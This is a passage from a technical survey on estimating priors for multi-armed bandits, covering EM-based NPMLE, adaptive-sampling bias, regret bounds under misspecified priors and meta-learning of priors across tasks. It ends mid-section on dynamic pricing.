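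When the numbers of pulls differ, the estimate is a weighted average of x̄ᵢ² − sᵢ², with weights proportional to 1/(v + sᵢ²)², so arms with more pulls count for more. This weighting removes the error in the example with identical arms. With equal weights, arms with one pull contribute +0.484 to the average and arms with two pulls contribute −0.121, which produces the false variance of 0.36. At v = 0 the weights are proportional to the square of the number of pulls, so arms with two pulls count four times as much and the contributions cancel (0.484 − 4 × 0.121 = 0).

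Adusumilli and colleagues derive the same equation from the posteriors. Under a prior with variance v, arm i has posterior mean x̄ᵢ·v/(v + sᵢ²) and posterior variance v·sᵢ²/(v + sᵢ²). The expected value of μᵢ² under the posterior is the squared posterior mean plus the posterior variance. Averaged over all possible data, it must equal its expected value under the prior, which is v. The estimate is the value of v for which the average over the observed arms agrees:

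(1/K) · Σ [ (x̄ᵢ·v/(v + sᵢ²))² + v·sᵢ²/(v + sᵢ²) ] = v.

Multiplying the earlier equation by v² and rearranging gives the same result. In the numerical example, v = 4 and s² = 1 give 0.8² × 5 + 0.8 = 4, which equals v. Posteriors must average out to the prior however the algorithm chose its pulls, but the identity behind the usual estimate relies on fixed numbers of pulls.

We can also use the equation to find v by starting with a guess, computing the left-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. In the example, starting from v = 1 gives 1.75, 2.66 and 3.37, and the sequence approaches 4. This is a case of the EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm, which alternates between computing posteriors under the current prior and refitting the prior to them.

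### NPMLE by the EM algorithm

Without the assumption of a Gaussian prior, the same method becomes nonparametric maximum likelihood (NPMLE), which the previous section described for coins. In practice, a program restricts the prior to a fine grid of possible means u₁, …, u_J and estimates the probability wⱼ of each:

1. Place the grid between the smallest and largest observed average, and give every point the weight 1/J.
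2. For each arm i and grid point j, compute the posterior probability that the arm's mean is uⱼ: rᵢⱼ = wⱼ·φ(x̄ᵢ; uⱼ, sᵢ²) / Σₗ wₗ·φ(x̄ᵢ; uₗ, sᵢ²).
3. Set each new weight wⱼ to the average of rᵢⱼ over the arms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood barely rises.

Suppose the grid has only the points 0 and 2, the noise variance is 1, and three arms have one pull each, with rewards 0, 0 and 2. With equal starting weights, the arms' posterior probabilities of the value 2 are 0.12, 0.12 and 0.88, so the new weight on 2 is their average, 0.37. If the third arm had instead averaged 2 over four pulls, its posterior probability would be above 0.999. The number of pulls affects the calculation only through sᵢ². *Empirical Bayes for correlated Gaussian sequence model* (2026) describes the same steps for observations with unequal standard errors.

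In *General maximum likelihood empirical Bayes estimation of normal means*, Jiang and Zhang (2009) used about 1,000 grid points and 100 iterations of the EM algorithm. They also tried moving the grid points during the calculation but gained little. Each iteration raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, and *Statistical Properties of Nonparametric MLE under Laplace Noise* (2026) uses this property to compute the estimate for Laplace noise. But EM can converge slowly. According to Koenker and Gu in *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist* (2024), this held the method back after Laird showed in 1978 how to compute the nonparametric maximum likelihood estimate (NPMLE) with EM. Newer programs are faster because they treat the problem as convex optimisation.

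When EM stops changing the weights, the estimated prior equals the average of the arms' posteriors under that prior. Adusumilli and colleagues call this condition self-consistency. It extends the Gaussian moment equation from one number to the whole distribution. A self-consistent prior can still be wrong. For example, a prior that puts all its weight on one point gives every arm a posterior equal to the prior, so it is self-consistent whatever the data. EM also cannot restore a weight that has reached zero, so the starting weights must all be positive.

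### Why Tweedie's formula fails

Some empirical Bayes methods skip the prior and work from the distribution of the observations. Efron, in *Two Modeling Strategies for Empirical Bayes Estimation* (2014), calls this f-modeling, as opposed to g-modeling, which estimates the prior. Robbins's rule for accident rates is an early example. The counterpart for Gaussian noise is Tweedie's formula:

E[μ | x̄] = x̄ + s² · (d/dx̄) log f(x̄),

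where f is the density of the observed averages. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* describes its use in genetics, where researchers estimate f from the observed effects of a large number of genetic variants and never need to know the prior.

The formula is correct for f_G, the density that the averages would have if the numbers of pulls were fixed. Under adaptive sampling, the true density of an arm's average and number of pulls is c times f_G. The factor c varies with x̄, so the slope of the true density's logarithm includes an extra term unrelated to the prior.

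In the earlier example with identical arms, the correct posterior mean is 0 for every arm. For an arm with two pulls and an average of 1, Tweedie's formula gives about −0.56 even when the density of averages among arms with two pulls is known exactly, so better density estimation cannot fix the error. The arm's first reward must have been between −1 and 1, or it would not have been pulled again. This makes high averages rarer than Gaussian noise alone would, and the formula wrongly treats their rarity as evidence of a low mean. Someone who knew the sampling rule could calculate c and correct for it, but maximum likelihood does not require this step.

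### Why CLOSE uses the same data twice

A different concern is that an arm's number of observations may predict its mean. *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (Chen, 2022) studies estimates of how often children from poor families in different US neighbourhoods grow up to have high incomes. Neighbourhoods with few such children had noisier estimates but tended to have better outcomes. A method that pulls all noisy estimates towards a common average therefore rates these neighbourhoods too low.

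Chen's method, CLOSE, has three steps:

1. Estimate the mean and spread of the true values as functions of the standard error.
2. Subtract that mean from each observation and divide by the spread, then estimate the remaining shape of the prior, preferably by NPMLE.
3. Use the result as a separate prior for each standard error.

In simulations based on 15 measures of economic mobility, CLOSE achieved more than 90 per cent of the possible reduction in squared error on every measure. Conventional shrinkage averaged 70 per cent and achieved as little as 40 per cent on some measures.

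In that application, the number of children in a neighbourhood did not depend on the outcomes, but in a bandit problem the number of pulls depends on the rewards. Adusumilli and colleagues argue that CLOSE therefore uses the same data twice, first to build a prior for arms with a given number of pulls and then to update that prior.

For example, let the prior be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, let the noise variance be 1, and suppose the algorithm pulls an arm a second time only if its first reward is positive. Arms with one pull then have a mean of −0.56 on average, because their only reward was negative. If one of these arms had a reward of −1, its correct posterior mean is −0.5. Using the exact distribution of means among arms with one pull as the prior, and then updating on the reward of −1, gives about −0.73 because the negative reward is counted twice. Adusumilli and colleagues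 therefore expect CLOSE to shrink too little in adaptive experiments, though they do not include it in their simulations.

The right method thus depends on why the sample sizes differ. If they reflect characteristics the arms had before the experiment, CLOSE may help. If an algorithm chose them based on the recorded rewards, standard maximum likelihood is appropriate. Both problems arise with the editor who gives more showings to headlines she privately favours, and neither method handles them without modification.

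### How well the methods estimate the arms' means

Adusumilli and colleagues tested the methods on simulated one-armed bandits, in which the only unknown is the mean of a single arm. The means came from a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 0.25, and the noise variance was 1. Thompson sampling or a UCB algorithm collected at most 50 observations in each experiment. The table shows the average squared error of the estimated means over 500 repetitions, for 100 and 5,000 experiments.

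| Source of the prior | Thompson, 100 | Thompson, 5,000 | UCB, 100 | UCB, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True prior | 0.0560 | 0.0562 | 0.0605 | 0.0607 |
| Gaussian, posterior moment matching | 0.0572 | 0.0563 | 0.0622 | 0.0607 |
| NPMLE | 0.0686 | 0.0570 | 0.0717 | 0.0613 |
| Gaussian, usual estimator (marginal moments) | 0.0646 | 0.0635 | 0.0720 | 0.0716 |
| None (each arm's own average) | 0.1744 | 0.1775 | 0.1959 | 0.1983 |

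With 5,000 experiments, both maximum likelihood methods come very close to the true prior. The usual estimator's error barely falls as the number of experiments grows, because most of that error comes from bias. Under Thompson sampling, though, it still achieves about 94 per cent of the improvement that the true prior would bring over the raw averages. NPMLE needs more data because it estimates a whole distribution. Under Thompson sampling, it does worse than the usual estimator with 100 experiments but better with 500, at 0.0605 against 0.0641.

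The usual estimator does much worse at recovering the prior itself. With 5,000 experiments under Thompson sampling, its root mean squared error is about 0.13 for both the prior mean and the prior variance (the true variance is only 0.25). With 100 experiments, both errors are about 0.15. Errors in the prior have a limited effect on the results in the table because, for most arms, their own data correct them, but a bandit algorithm starting on a new arm has only the prior to use.

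In a second simulation, half of the arms had a mean of −1 and the other half a mean of 3, so a Gaussian prior fits badly. With 5,000 experiments under Thompson sampling, the squared error was 0.1205 for posterior moment matching and 0.1228 for the usual estimator, compared with 0.2047 without shrinkage. NPMLE had an error of 0.0004, and the true prior had an error of 0.0000. With 100 experiments, the error of NPMLE was still only 0.0139. This case is easy for NPMLE because the two groups are four noise standard deviations apart. Overlapping groups would be harder to separate.

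Assuming the wrong family for the prior also distorted the estimate of the prior variance. If all arms have the same fixed number of pulls, the Gaussian moment equation recovers the variance of any prior with mean 0. This no longer holds under adaptive sampling, because the posteriors from a wrong family need not average out to the true prior. In the simulation with two groups, the true variance was 4. As the number of experiments rose from 100 to 5,000, the typical error of posterior moment matching stayed at about 0.4, while that of NPMLE fell from about 0.19 to 0.02.

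### The ASOS experiments

Adusumilli and colleagues then applied the methods to the ASOS A/B tests. Liu, Cardoso and colleagues had released data on 78 of these experiments, with results recorded once or twice a day, in *Datasets for Online Controlled Experiments* (2021). Adusumilli and colleagues dropped the 17 that compared several new versions at once, which left 61. The raw differences between treatment and control were about one in a thousand, from samples of around 100,000.

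The NPMLE puts most of its weight near zero and gives each of the four largest effects its own point. Adusumilli and colleagues take this as a sign that large effects are more common than a Gaussian prior would imply, but urge caution because they have only 61 experiments. The choice of prior also changes individual estimates. Two experiments with fairly large observed effects had very noisy data, and NPMLE pulled their estimates towards zero strongly enough to change their rank. It also pulled effects near zero closer to zero, whereas the Gaussian methods left them almost unchanged. The few large effects raise the variance of a fitted Gaussian, so it shrinks the many small ones too little.

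It is unclear whether these data test the method under adaptive sampling. Adusumilli and colleagues state that ASOS used an adaptive rule, unknown to them, to decide when to stop each experiment. Liu and colleagues, two of whom worked at ASOS, write that the data were "collected without early stopping". The method is valid in either case, but if Liu and colleagues are right, the application shows only that the estimated prior looks plausible on ordinary experiments. The true effects are also unknown, so no one can check which estimates were more accurate. The evidence that the method works under adaptive sampling comes from the proofs and simulations.

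### What the theory guarantees

The theoretical results bound the excess squared error, which is the average squared error minus what it would be with the true prior. For a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and independent experiments, the proof is short if one estimates each arm's prior from the other arms. The ratio of the excess error to that of the raw averages is then at most the expected squared relative error in the estimated prior precision, 1/v. For example, if the precision is typically off by 10 per cent, the excess error is at most 1 per cent of what it would be without shrinkage. With K experiments and standard regularity conditions, the ratio falls as 1/K.

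For NPMLE, Adusumilli and colleagues prove that the excess error is at most of order

(log K) · ((log K)²/K)^(1 − 1/q),

where q is a whole number of at least 2 that describes how smooth the distribution of the data is. For q = 2 the rate is 1/√K up to logarithmic factors, and it approaches 1/K for smoother distributions. With fixed sample sizes, NPMLE is known to reach 1/K up to logarithmic factors. It is an open question whether the slower rate reflects a real cost of adaptive sampling or a limit of the proof.

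The theorem requires, among other things, that the prior have bounded support, the experiments be independent, and the ratio of each sample size to the average stay between fixed positive limits. Adusumilli and colleagues verify the conditions for a two-stage trial that experimenters stop early if the first result is extreme.

Bandit problems easily violate two of these conditions. If all the arms belong to one problem, they compete for pulls, so their data are not independent. The likelihood still splits, and Adusumilli and colleagues suggest the method for cases such as an advertising system with 5,910 ads, but the NPMLE theorem does not cover such cases. For a Gaussian prior, they state that the 1/K rate also holds without independence, under stronger conditions that they do not spell out. Long runs can also violate the limit on sample sizes, because UCB1 pulls a clearly inferior arm only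 on the order of log n times in n rounds, so that arm's share of the pulls tends to zero.

The theory also assumes Gaussian rewards with a known noise variance. For 0–1 rewards, a Gaussian likelihood is a good approximation when each arm has many pulls and the means are close together, as in the ASOS data, but a poor one for a headline shown only twice. In that case, the EM algorithm can replace the Gaussian density with μ^s·(1−μ)^f, the probability of observing s clicks and f non-clicks when the click rate is μ. The sampling rule still drops out of the likelihood, although a few showings per headline may not be enough to identify the prior.

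All these guarantees concern estimating the arms' effects after the experiment, and they do not bound the regret of a bandit algorithm that acts on the estimated prior. Adusumilli and colleagues extend them to some decisions made at the end of the experiment, such as launching every change whose estimated effect is positive. For these decisions, the expected loss per experiment, compared with knowing the prior, is at most the square root of the excess squared error. Posterior moment matching had an excess of 0.0001 in the first simulation, which implies an expected loss of at most 0.01.

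An algorithm can re-estimate the prior while it is still choosing arms, and the likelihood still factors in the same way because the estimate is a function of past rewards. But errors in early estimates reduce reward, and they can keep the algorithm from pulling the arms that would correct them.

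## How much the prior is worth and what an error in it costs

Learning the prior is worthwhile only if an algorithm does noticeably better with the true prior than with none, and if errors in the estimate do not cancel that gain. Both conditions depend on the number of rounds. With enough rounds, an algorithm that ignores the prior does almost as well as the best one that knows it, but when there are few rounds, knowing the prior or getting it wrong can make a large difference.

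### What the true prior adds in the long run

Lai (1987), in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, proposed a rule based on upper confidence bounds that makes no use of a prior. He proved that as the number of rounds grows, the rule is optimal both for fixed means and on average over a prior. Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, write it out for Gaussian rewards. After one pull of each arm, it always pulls the arm with the highest value of

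x̄ + σ·√(2·g(n/k)/k),

where x̄ is the arm's average reward, k is its number of pulls, and g(x) is log x or 1, whichever is larger. UCB1 has log n where this rule has log(n/k), so Lai's margin shrinks faster as an arm accumulates pulls. Other choices of g also work if g(x) grows like log x, x·g(x) stays bounded on every finite range, and g does not fall too far below the logarithm. For large x it must be at least log x + ξ·log log x for some ξ above −3/2.

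The Bayes regret of this rule grows as log² n, and a short calculation shows why. Take σ = 1. Ren and Zhang prove that, after the initial pulls, an arm whose mean is Δ below the best adds at most

[2·log(nΔ²) + 15.8]/Δ

to the regret, with the logarithm again replaced by 1 if it is smaller. Small gaps are therefore the expensive ones, down to about 1/√n, below which the arms are so similar that choosing the wrong one costs little. Under a smooth prior, all small gaps are about equally likely, with some density q near zero. Averaging the leading term over gaps from 1/√n to 1, and substituting u = log(nΔ²), gives

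∫ q·2·log(nΔ²)/Δ dΔ = q·∫ u du = ½·q·log² n,

where u runs from 0 to log n.

No algorithm can improve on this leading term, even one that knows the prior and plans every pull optimally. Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, gives a slightly more general version of Lai's lower bound. For independent arms and large n,

BR(n)/log² n ≥ ½·Σₐ ∫ hₐ(θ*ₐ) dH₋ₐ in the limit.

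Here hₐ is the prior density of arm a's parameter (its mean, for Gaussian rewards with σ = 1), θ*ₐ is the largest parameter among the other arms, and the integral averages over the other arms' parameters. Each integral is the density of a near-tie between arm a and the best other arm, the q in the calculation above. For two arms whose means come from a Gaussian with variance 1, the leading term is about 0.28·log² n, which is about 13 after a thousand rounds and 54 after a million.

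With 0–1 rewards and uniform priors, the constant multiplying log² n is (K − 1)/(2(K + 1)), so it hardly depends on the number of arms, K. (Kaufmann's figure is twice as large because it omits the factor of ½.) In Kaufmann's simulations with 5 to 20 arms and up to 20,000 rounds, however, the lower-order terms of the Bayes regret increased markedly with the number of arms.

These results require the prior to have a positive density, so that near-ties occur, and the integral to be finite. Lai's matching upper bound also requires the parameters to lie in a bounded range, which must be given to the rule. A prior concentrated on a few values does not meet these conditions. Suppose two arms have success probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 in an unknown order. If an algorithm is given these two values, every pull of either arm provides information about the order. Its chance of a mistake falls exponentially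 with the number of pulls, and its total regret stays bounded however long it runs. An algorithm that must work for any pair of means has to keep pulling the worse arm, which adds regret of order log n.

### Few rounds and many arms

The benefit of a smooth prior lies in the terms that log² n eventually swamps. Atsidakou, Kveton and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds*, study BayesUCB, which computes its upper confidence bounds from the posterior. Let δ be the failure probability allowed for each bound. As long as the bounds hold, BayesUCB with a Gaussian prior of variance σ₀² pulls an arm with gap Δ at most

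8σ²·log(1/δ)/Δ² − σ²/σ₀²

times. Without a prior, only the first term would remain. The second is the number of pulls at which an arm's data and the prior carry equal weight, so in this bound the prior replaces that many pulls of each inferior arm. With δ = 1/n, the first term keeps growing with n and the saving stays fixed.

By the same calculation, the Beta(20, 180) prior saves up to 200 showings per headline, or 2,000 across ten headlines, which matters little to a site with ten million visitors. Across 5,000 products, it would replace up to a million showings. A shop with only 10,000 showings can give each product two on average, so most of what it knows about any one product must come from the prior.

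Simulations at moderate horizons are consistent with this. Atsidakou and colleagues ran UCB1 and BayesUCB with the true prior for 1,000 rounds, using ten arms in the main experiment. BayesUCB had lower regret than UCB1 in every setting they tried, and its regret fell as the prior narrowed.

When there are very many arms, pulling each one even once uses up many of the available pulls. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, simulated simple algorithms that skip this step and favour the arms with the highest posterior means. With many arms, these did better than Thompson sampling and UCB, even with a noisy prior. But each arm had its own prior, so the algorithms could favour promising arms from the start. A prior shared by all arms cannot rank them before the first pull, but it can help an algorithm judge how far to discount a high first reward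 as luck and whether an arm is already good enough to stop searching.

### A prior that is too narrow

N(a, b) denotes a Gaussian with mean a and variance b. Suppose an algorithm chooses between a known arm that always pays 0 and a new arm whose mean μ is drawn from N(0, 1) and whose rewards have noise variance 1. Someone who knew μ would earn the larger of μ and 0 in each round, which is 0.40 on average. But the algorithm has learned the wrong prior, N(−0.5, 0.1²).

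Thompson sampling tries the new arm only when its draw for that arm exceeds 0, which is five standard deviations above the learned mean. This happens with probability of about 3 in 10 million. Pulling the known arm gives no information about the new one, so the probability is the same in every round. Over 1,000 rounds, the algorithm has about a 1 in 3,500 chance of ever trying the new arm, and it forgoes an average reward of about 0.4 per round, or 400 in total.

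One good reward would hardly help, because the learned prior counts as much as 100 pulls. After a reward of 1, the posterior mean is −0.485 and the chance of pulling the arm again in the next round is still about 5 in 10 million. If the true mean is 1, the posterior mean reaches 0 only after about 50 pulls.

Widening the learned prior to N(−0.5, 1) does not correct its mean, but it raises the chance of trying the new arm in the first round to about 31 per cent. After a first reward of 1, the posterior mean is 0.25 and the chance of pulling the arm again in the next round is 64 per cent.

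Ordinary data can produce such a narrow prior. Suppose the algorithm has seen two earlier tasks and knows the new arm's mean in each, −0.6 and −0.4. Fitting a Gaussian by maximum likelihood gives N(−0.5, 0.1²). Two draws from N(0, 1) fall within 0.2 of each other about 11 per cent of the time, so the estimated standard deviation is 0.1 or less equally often.

If the two means had been 0.4 and 0.6, the learned prior would be N(0.5, 0.1²), which is just as narrow. But the error would correct itself, because the algorithm would pull the new arm from the start and observe its rewards. If μ is negative, the posterior mean falls to 0 after about 50/|μ| pulls. Each pull loses |μ|, so the total loss by then is about 50, however bad the arm is. That is substantial over 1,000 rounds, but the loss grows more slowly afterward. The lasting damage comes from a prior that is both narrow and centered too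 low for an arm.

### A bound for any error in the prior

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, bound the loss for any pair of priors. Let P be the true prior and Q the one that the algorithm uses. They measure the error by the total variation distance TV(P, Q), the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It is 0 if the priors are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose that under P the best and worst arms' means never differ by more than B. Then the expected total reward of Thompson sampling with Q differs from its reward with P by at most

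2·n²·TV(P, Q)·B.

The bound holds for priors of any shape, including ones with correlated arms, and does not depend on the number of arms. The proof compares the two versions of the algorithm. Here, ε denotes TV(P, Q).

1. After the same history, each version chooses its arm from a single posterior draw. Their choice probabilities therefore differ by no more than the total variation distance between the two posteriors.
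2. Averaged over the histories that arise under the true prior, that distance is at most 2ε. For given means, the history has the same distribution whichever prior produced them, so the joint distributions of means and history are only ε apart. Conditioning on the history adds at most another ε, because the histories themselves may be more common under one prior than the other.
3. Adding this up over n rounds, the distributions of the two versions' complete histories are at most 2nε apart. One can think of this as the chance that the versions ever part ways.
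4. If they do, the loss is at most B per round, or nB in total. Multiplying by 2nε gives the bound.

So one factor of n comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of rounds a mistake can last.

If an algorithm bases each choice on several posterior draws, its bound is multiplied by the number of draws. Some Bayesian algorithms have no such bound. For example, if an algorithm always pulls a certain arm when the prior gives it any chance of being best, a tiny change in the prior could change its behaviour completely. Gaussian priors allow the arms' means to be unbounded, but a similar bound holds with B replaced by the spread of the arms' prior means plus a multiple of the prior's standard deviation. That multiple grows very slowly with the number of arms and with 1/ε. If two Gaussian priors have independent arms with the same variance σ₀² and differ only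 in their centres, ε is at most the distance between the centres divided by σ₀. An error of a given size in the centre therefore matters more when the arms are similar.

In the worst case, the loss does grow with the square of the horizon n. Simchowitz and colleagues construct two priors on means between 0 and 1 for which the loss is close to n²ε/2, a quarter of the upper bound. Their example has many more arms than rounds and an ε far below 1/n. An algorithm would lose the same amount if, in every round, it had probability ε of making a mistake that reduced its reward by 1 in each round from then on.

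The loss cannot exceed nB, so the theorem is informative only when ε is below 1/(2n). The worked example is far outside this range. The distance from N(0, 1) is 0.82 for the narrow prior and 0.20 for the widened one, and even for the widened prior 2nε exceeds 1 by the third round. So the theorem does not explain why widening helped.

Total variation is also symmetric. If N(−0.5, 0.1²) were the true prior and the algorithm used N(0, 1), the distance would still be 0.82, but the algorithm would soon learn that the new arm was poor. Thompson sampling has the same long-run rate as Lai's rule, so the leading term 2·log(nΔ²)/Δ gives a loss of about 22 over 1,000 rounds, compared with 400 when the priors were the other way round.

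### How many past tasks this requires

Simchowitz and colleagues also work out how many past tasks are enough to bring the estimated prior within a chosen distance of the true one. For 0–1 rewards and a separate Beta prior for each arm, they use some tasks purely for exploration. In the first m/K of these, the algorithm opens with at least two pulls of arm 1, in the next m/K with the same number of pulls of arm 2, and so on. It then solves for each arm's Beta parameters from the first two moments. Because the schedule is fixed in advance, these data are free of the bias that adaptive sampling causes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance is no more than ε if

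m ≥ C·K²·log(K/δ)/ε²,

where C depends on the true prior. To keep the loss below a share η of the largest possible loss, nB, one needs ε = η/(2n), and therefore

m ≥ 4C·K²·n²·log(K/δ)/η².

Doubling the length of the tasks quadruples the number of past tasks that this guarantee requires, and so does halving the tolerated loss.

If the prior is Gaussian and the arms may be correlated, the sufficient number rises to order K⁴/ε², because the algorithm must estimate a covariance for every pair of arms. With six arms and ε = 0.01, K⁴/ε² is about 13 million, not counting the unspecified constant factor.

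Far fewer tasks than the guarantee requires were enough in the paper's own simulation, which had six arms in two highly correlated groups of three and only ten rounds per task. After 5,000 exploratory tasks, Thompson sampling with the estimated means and covariances performed nearly as well as with the true prior, not counting the reward lost during exploration. A version that learned only the prior means, and assumed independent arms with variance 1, levelled off at a much lower reward. The guarantee covers the worst pair of priors at a given distance, and errors in Gaussian priors on a few arms lose much less reward than that worst case.

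### Recovering from a bad prior

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, bound the regret of Thompson sampling on a single problem, rather than its average over problems, in terms of the probability p that the prior gave to that problem. They study two arms and two candidate models, each of which specifies the reward distributions of both arms. In the worst case, regret over n rounds is of order √(n/p) when p is small and √((1 − p)·n) when p is close to 1. The upper bounds assume that no single reward is more than a fixed factor likelier under one model than under the other, and Liu and Li prove lower bounds that match them in n and p.

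Their example for small p has the same structure as the worked failure. Arm 2 succeeds half the time under both models, while arm 1 succeeds with probability ½ + Δ under the true model and ½ − Δ under the false one. Only pulls of arm 1 give evidence about which model is true, and at first the algorithm pulls it with probability p. The algorithm needs about 1/Δ² pulls of arm 1 to tell the models apart, which takes about 1/(pΔ²) rounds. It loses nearly Δ in each, for a total of about 1/(pΔ). Regret is largest when this takes all n rounds, which happens at Δ ≈ 1/√(pn), and it is then about √(n/p). Reducing p from 0.1 to 0.001 makes this worst-case regret ten times as large.

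In the proof, pₜ is the posterior probability of the true model. Whichever arm the algorithm pulls, the expected value of 1/pₜ after the next reward equals its current value, so 1/pₜ is a martingale. By a standard martingale inequality, the chance that pₜ ever falls to a tenth of its starting value is at most one in ten. Misleading rewards can therefore make a poor prior worse, but they are unlikely to make it very much worse.

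This result suggests a smaller loss over long runs than the n² bound does. Suppose the true prior puts all its weight on one model and the algorithm's prior gives that model probability 0.9999. The total variation distance is then 0.0001. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound of Simchowitz and colleagues is 20,000·B, twice the largest possible loss, whereas √((1 − p)·n) is 1. A small error in the prior can mislead the algorithm repeatedly when there are more arms than rounds, but not when there are only two arms and two models.

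Some cost is unavoidable if the prior confidently favours the wrong arm. Shufaro, Benor and Mannor (2026), in *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making*, consider a prior that leaves a total probability of p for all arms but the wrong one. Write L₀ = log((1 − p)(K − 1)/p) for the log-odds of the wrong arm against the best one. They construct a problem with gap Δ in which the regret before the algorithm identifies the best arm, with error probability δ, is at least

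[(1 − δ)·L₀ + 2·log(1/(2.4δ)) − 1] / [4·log((1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ))].

The bound applies to any algorithm that never pulls an arm with higher probability than another arm to which it assigns a higher probability of being best. In the paper's example, the arms are eight dose levels of a chemotherapy drug, and the prior puts 80 per cent probability on the wrong one. With Δ = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 6.0, equivalent to 30 rounds at a dose with that gap. Only about a third of this comes from the prior's confidence. Raising that confidence to 99.9 per cent would add 3.4 to the bound.

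The bound grows with the logarithm of 1/p, much more slowly than the 1/√p of Liu and Li. When every round brings informative rewards, each round shifts the log-odds by a similar amount, so the time to overturn the prior is proportional to the initial log-odds. In Liu and Li's example, informative rewards are rare because the prior makes the algorithm unlikely to pull the arm that provides them.

### A prior that is too wide

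The opposite error costs extra exploration. Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy (2026), in *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, show how the spread of the prior affects the regret of Thompson sampling when actions are vectors. An action a has length at most r, and its mean reward is the inner product of a with an unknown vector θ of d coefficients. The K-armed bandit is the special case in which each arm is its own unit vector and d = K. With the prior N(0, Σ₀) on θ, Thompson sampling has a Bayes regret of at most order

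σ·d·√n + d·r·√tr(Σ₀),

up to logarithmic factors, where tr(Σ₀) is the sum of the coefficients' prior variances. The second term is a one-off cost of exploring all d dimensions until the remaining uncertainty is comparable to the noise. It grows with the spread of the prior but not with the number of rounds. The first term does grow with the number of rounds, but it depends on the noise instead of the prior. Zhu and colleagues also give a lower bound that indicates the one-off cost is unavoidable.

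In an earlier bound by Kalkanli and Özgür (2020), the spread of the prior multiplied √n, which makes that bound much larger than the new one when the prior is wide. For d = 10, r = σ = 1 and n = 10,000, a prior variance of 1 for each coefficient makes the new bound 1,000 + 32 and the earlier one about 3,300, ignoring constants and logarithms. A variance of 100 makes them 1,000 + 316 and about 31,600.

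The theorem assumes that the prior is correct, so a wide prior there means that the coefficients really do vary widely. A further argument, which Liu and Li use for a single true model, extends it to priors that are wider than the truth. Suppose the density of the true prior P is nowhere more than c times that of the prior Q that the algorithm uses. Regret is never negative for any set of means, so its average over P is at most c times its average over Q:

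BR(under P) ≤ c·BR(under Q).

In the worked example, the density of the true prior, N(0, 1), is nowhere more than 1.6 times that of N(−0.5, 2). Thompson sampling with the second prior therefore has at most 1.6 times the Bayes regret it would have if that prior were true. If the learned prior is instead N(−0.5, 0.1²), the ratio has no finite bound, and at μ = 1 it exceeds 10⁴⁷. A prior that is too wide understates the probability of the true values by a modest factor, whereas one that is too narrow can give them almost no probability. Some algorithms therefore use prior widening, which enlarges an estimated variance before using it.

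The asymmetry weakens as the number of arms grows. With K independent arms, c is the product of one factor per arm, so a standard deviation that is 10 per cent too large gives c = 1.1ᴷ, which is 2.6 for ten arms but almost 14,000 for a hundred. At a hundred arms the guarantee is useless, although the actual loss may be much smaller than the guarantee allows. The one-off loss from an overly wide prior also occurs once per task, so an algorithm that starts each of a thousand short tasks with the same prior incurs it a thousand times.

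In a short task with many arms, a wide prior can be as harmful as a narrow one. Suppose there are 200 rounds, a known arm that gives a reward of 0, and 100 new arms whose means come from N(−0.5, 0.1²). With the true prior, Thompson sampling has less than a 1 per cent chance of ever leaving the known arm. With N(−0.5, 1), each new arm has a 31 per cent chance of a draw above 0 in the first round, so at least one almost certainly gets such a draw. In 200 rounds the algorithm can pull each new arm only twice, which is not enough to rule them all out. It therefore loses about 0.5 in nearly every round, or close to 100 in total, about as much as if it never pulled the known arm. Widening the prior is thus least safe when there are few rounds and many arms, which is also when knowing the true prior helps most.

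## Estimating the prior over successive tasks and using it as if true

A plug-in algorithm estimates the prior from past tasks and then runs an ordinary Bayesian bandit algorithm as if the estimate were true. Azizi, Kveton and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning for Simple Regret Minimization*, motivate this with a website that keeps testing new page designs. Dark designs usually do better than light ones, but the site starts every test afresh and uses some of its visitors to relearn this. Because light designs sometimes win, the site should keep them as options but start each test with a prior that favours dark designs, which the data can outweigh.

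### The procedure and its choices

The plug-in procedure has six steps:

1. In the first few tasks, run an algorithm that needs no learned prior, such as UCB1 or Thompson sampling with a very wide prior.
2. Begin every task, including later ones, with some exploratory rounds, and choose the arms for these at random or by a fixed schedule.
3. After each task, estimate its parameters, for example the mean of each arm.
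4. Pool the estimates from all past tasks into a prior. Their average estimates the prior mean, and their covariance minus the part due to noise estimates the prior covariance.
5. Widen the estimated prior by a margin that shrinks as tasks accumulate.
6. Run Thompson sampling with this prior in the next task, then return to step 3.

A long first phase delays the benefit of using the estimated prior, but its regret is no higher than that of starting each task afresh. A short first phase is riskier, because a prior fitted to two or three tasks can be so narrow that the algorithm never tries a good arm.

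The exploratory rounds in step 2 provide data on every arm and prevent adaptive sampling from biasing the estimates. However, they reduce the reward in every task, even after the algorithm has learned the prior well. Using all rounds in step 3 gives much more data but brings the bias back, unless the statistician uses the likelihood method of Adusumilli and colleagues, which has no regret guarantee.

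If the covariance is already known, step 4 can estimate the mean alone, which takes far fewer tasks. Widening matters mainly when the covariance is also estimated. For step 6, Azizi and colleagues analyse a version that estimates the prior once and keeps it, which is easier to study. Re-estimating after every task lets later data correct a poor first estimate. *Meta-Thompson Sampling* (2021) and *No Regrets for Learning the Prior in Bandits* (2021) keep a distribution over possible priors instead of a single estimate.

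### Pricing one product after another

Bastani, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Meta Dynamic Pricing*, apply the procedure to a shop that sells a series of related products and can change their prices. Each product is a task, each selling period is a round, and the possible prices are the arms. Demand at price p is

demand = ⟨α, x⟩ + p·⟨β, x⟩ + noise.

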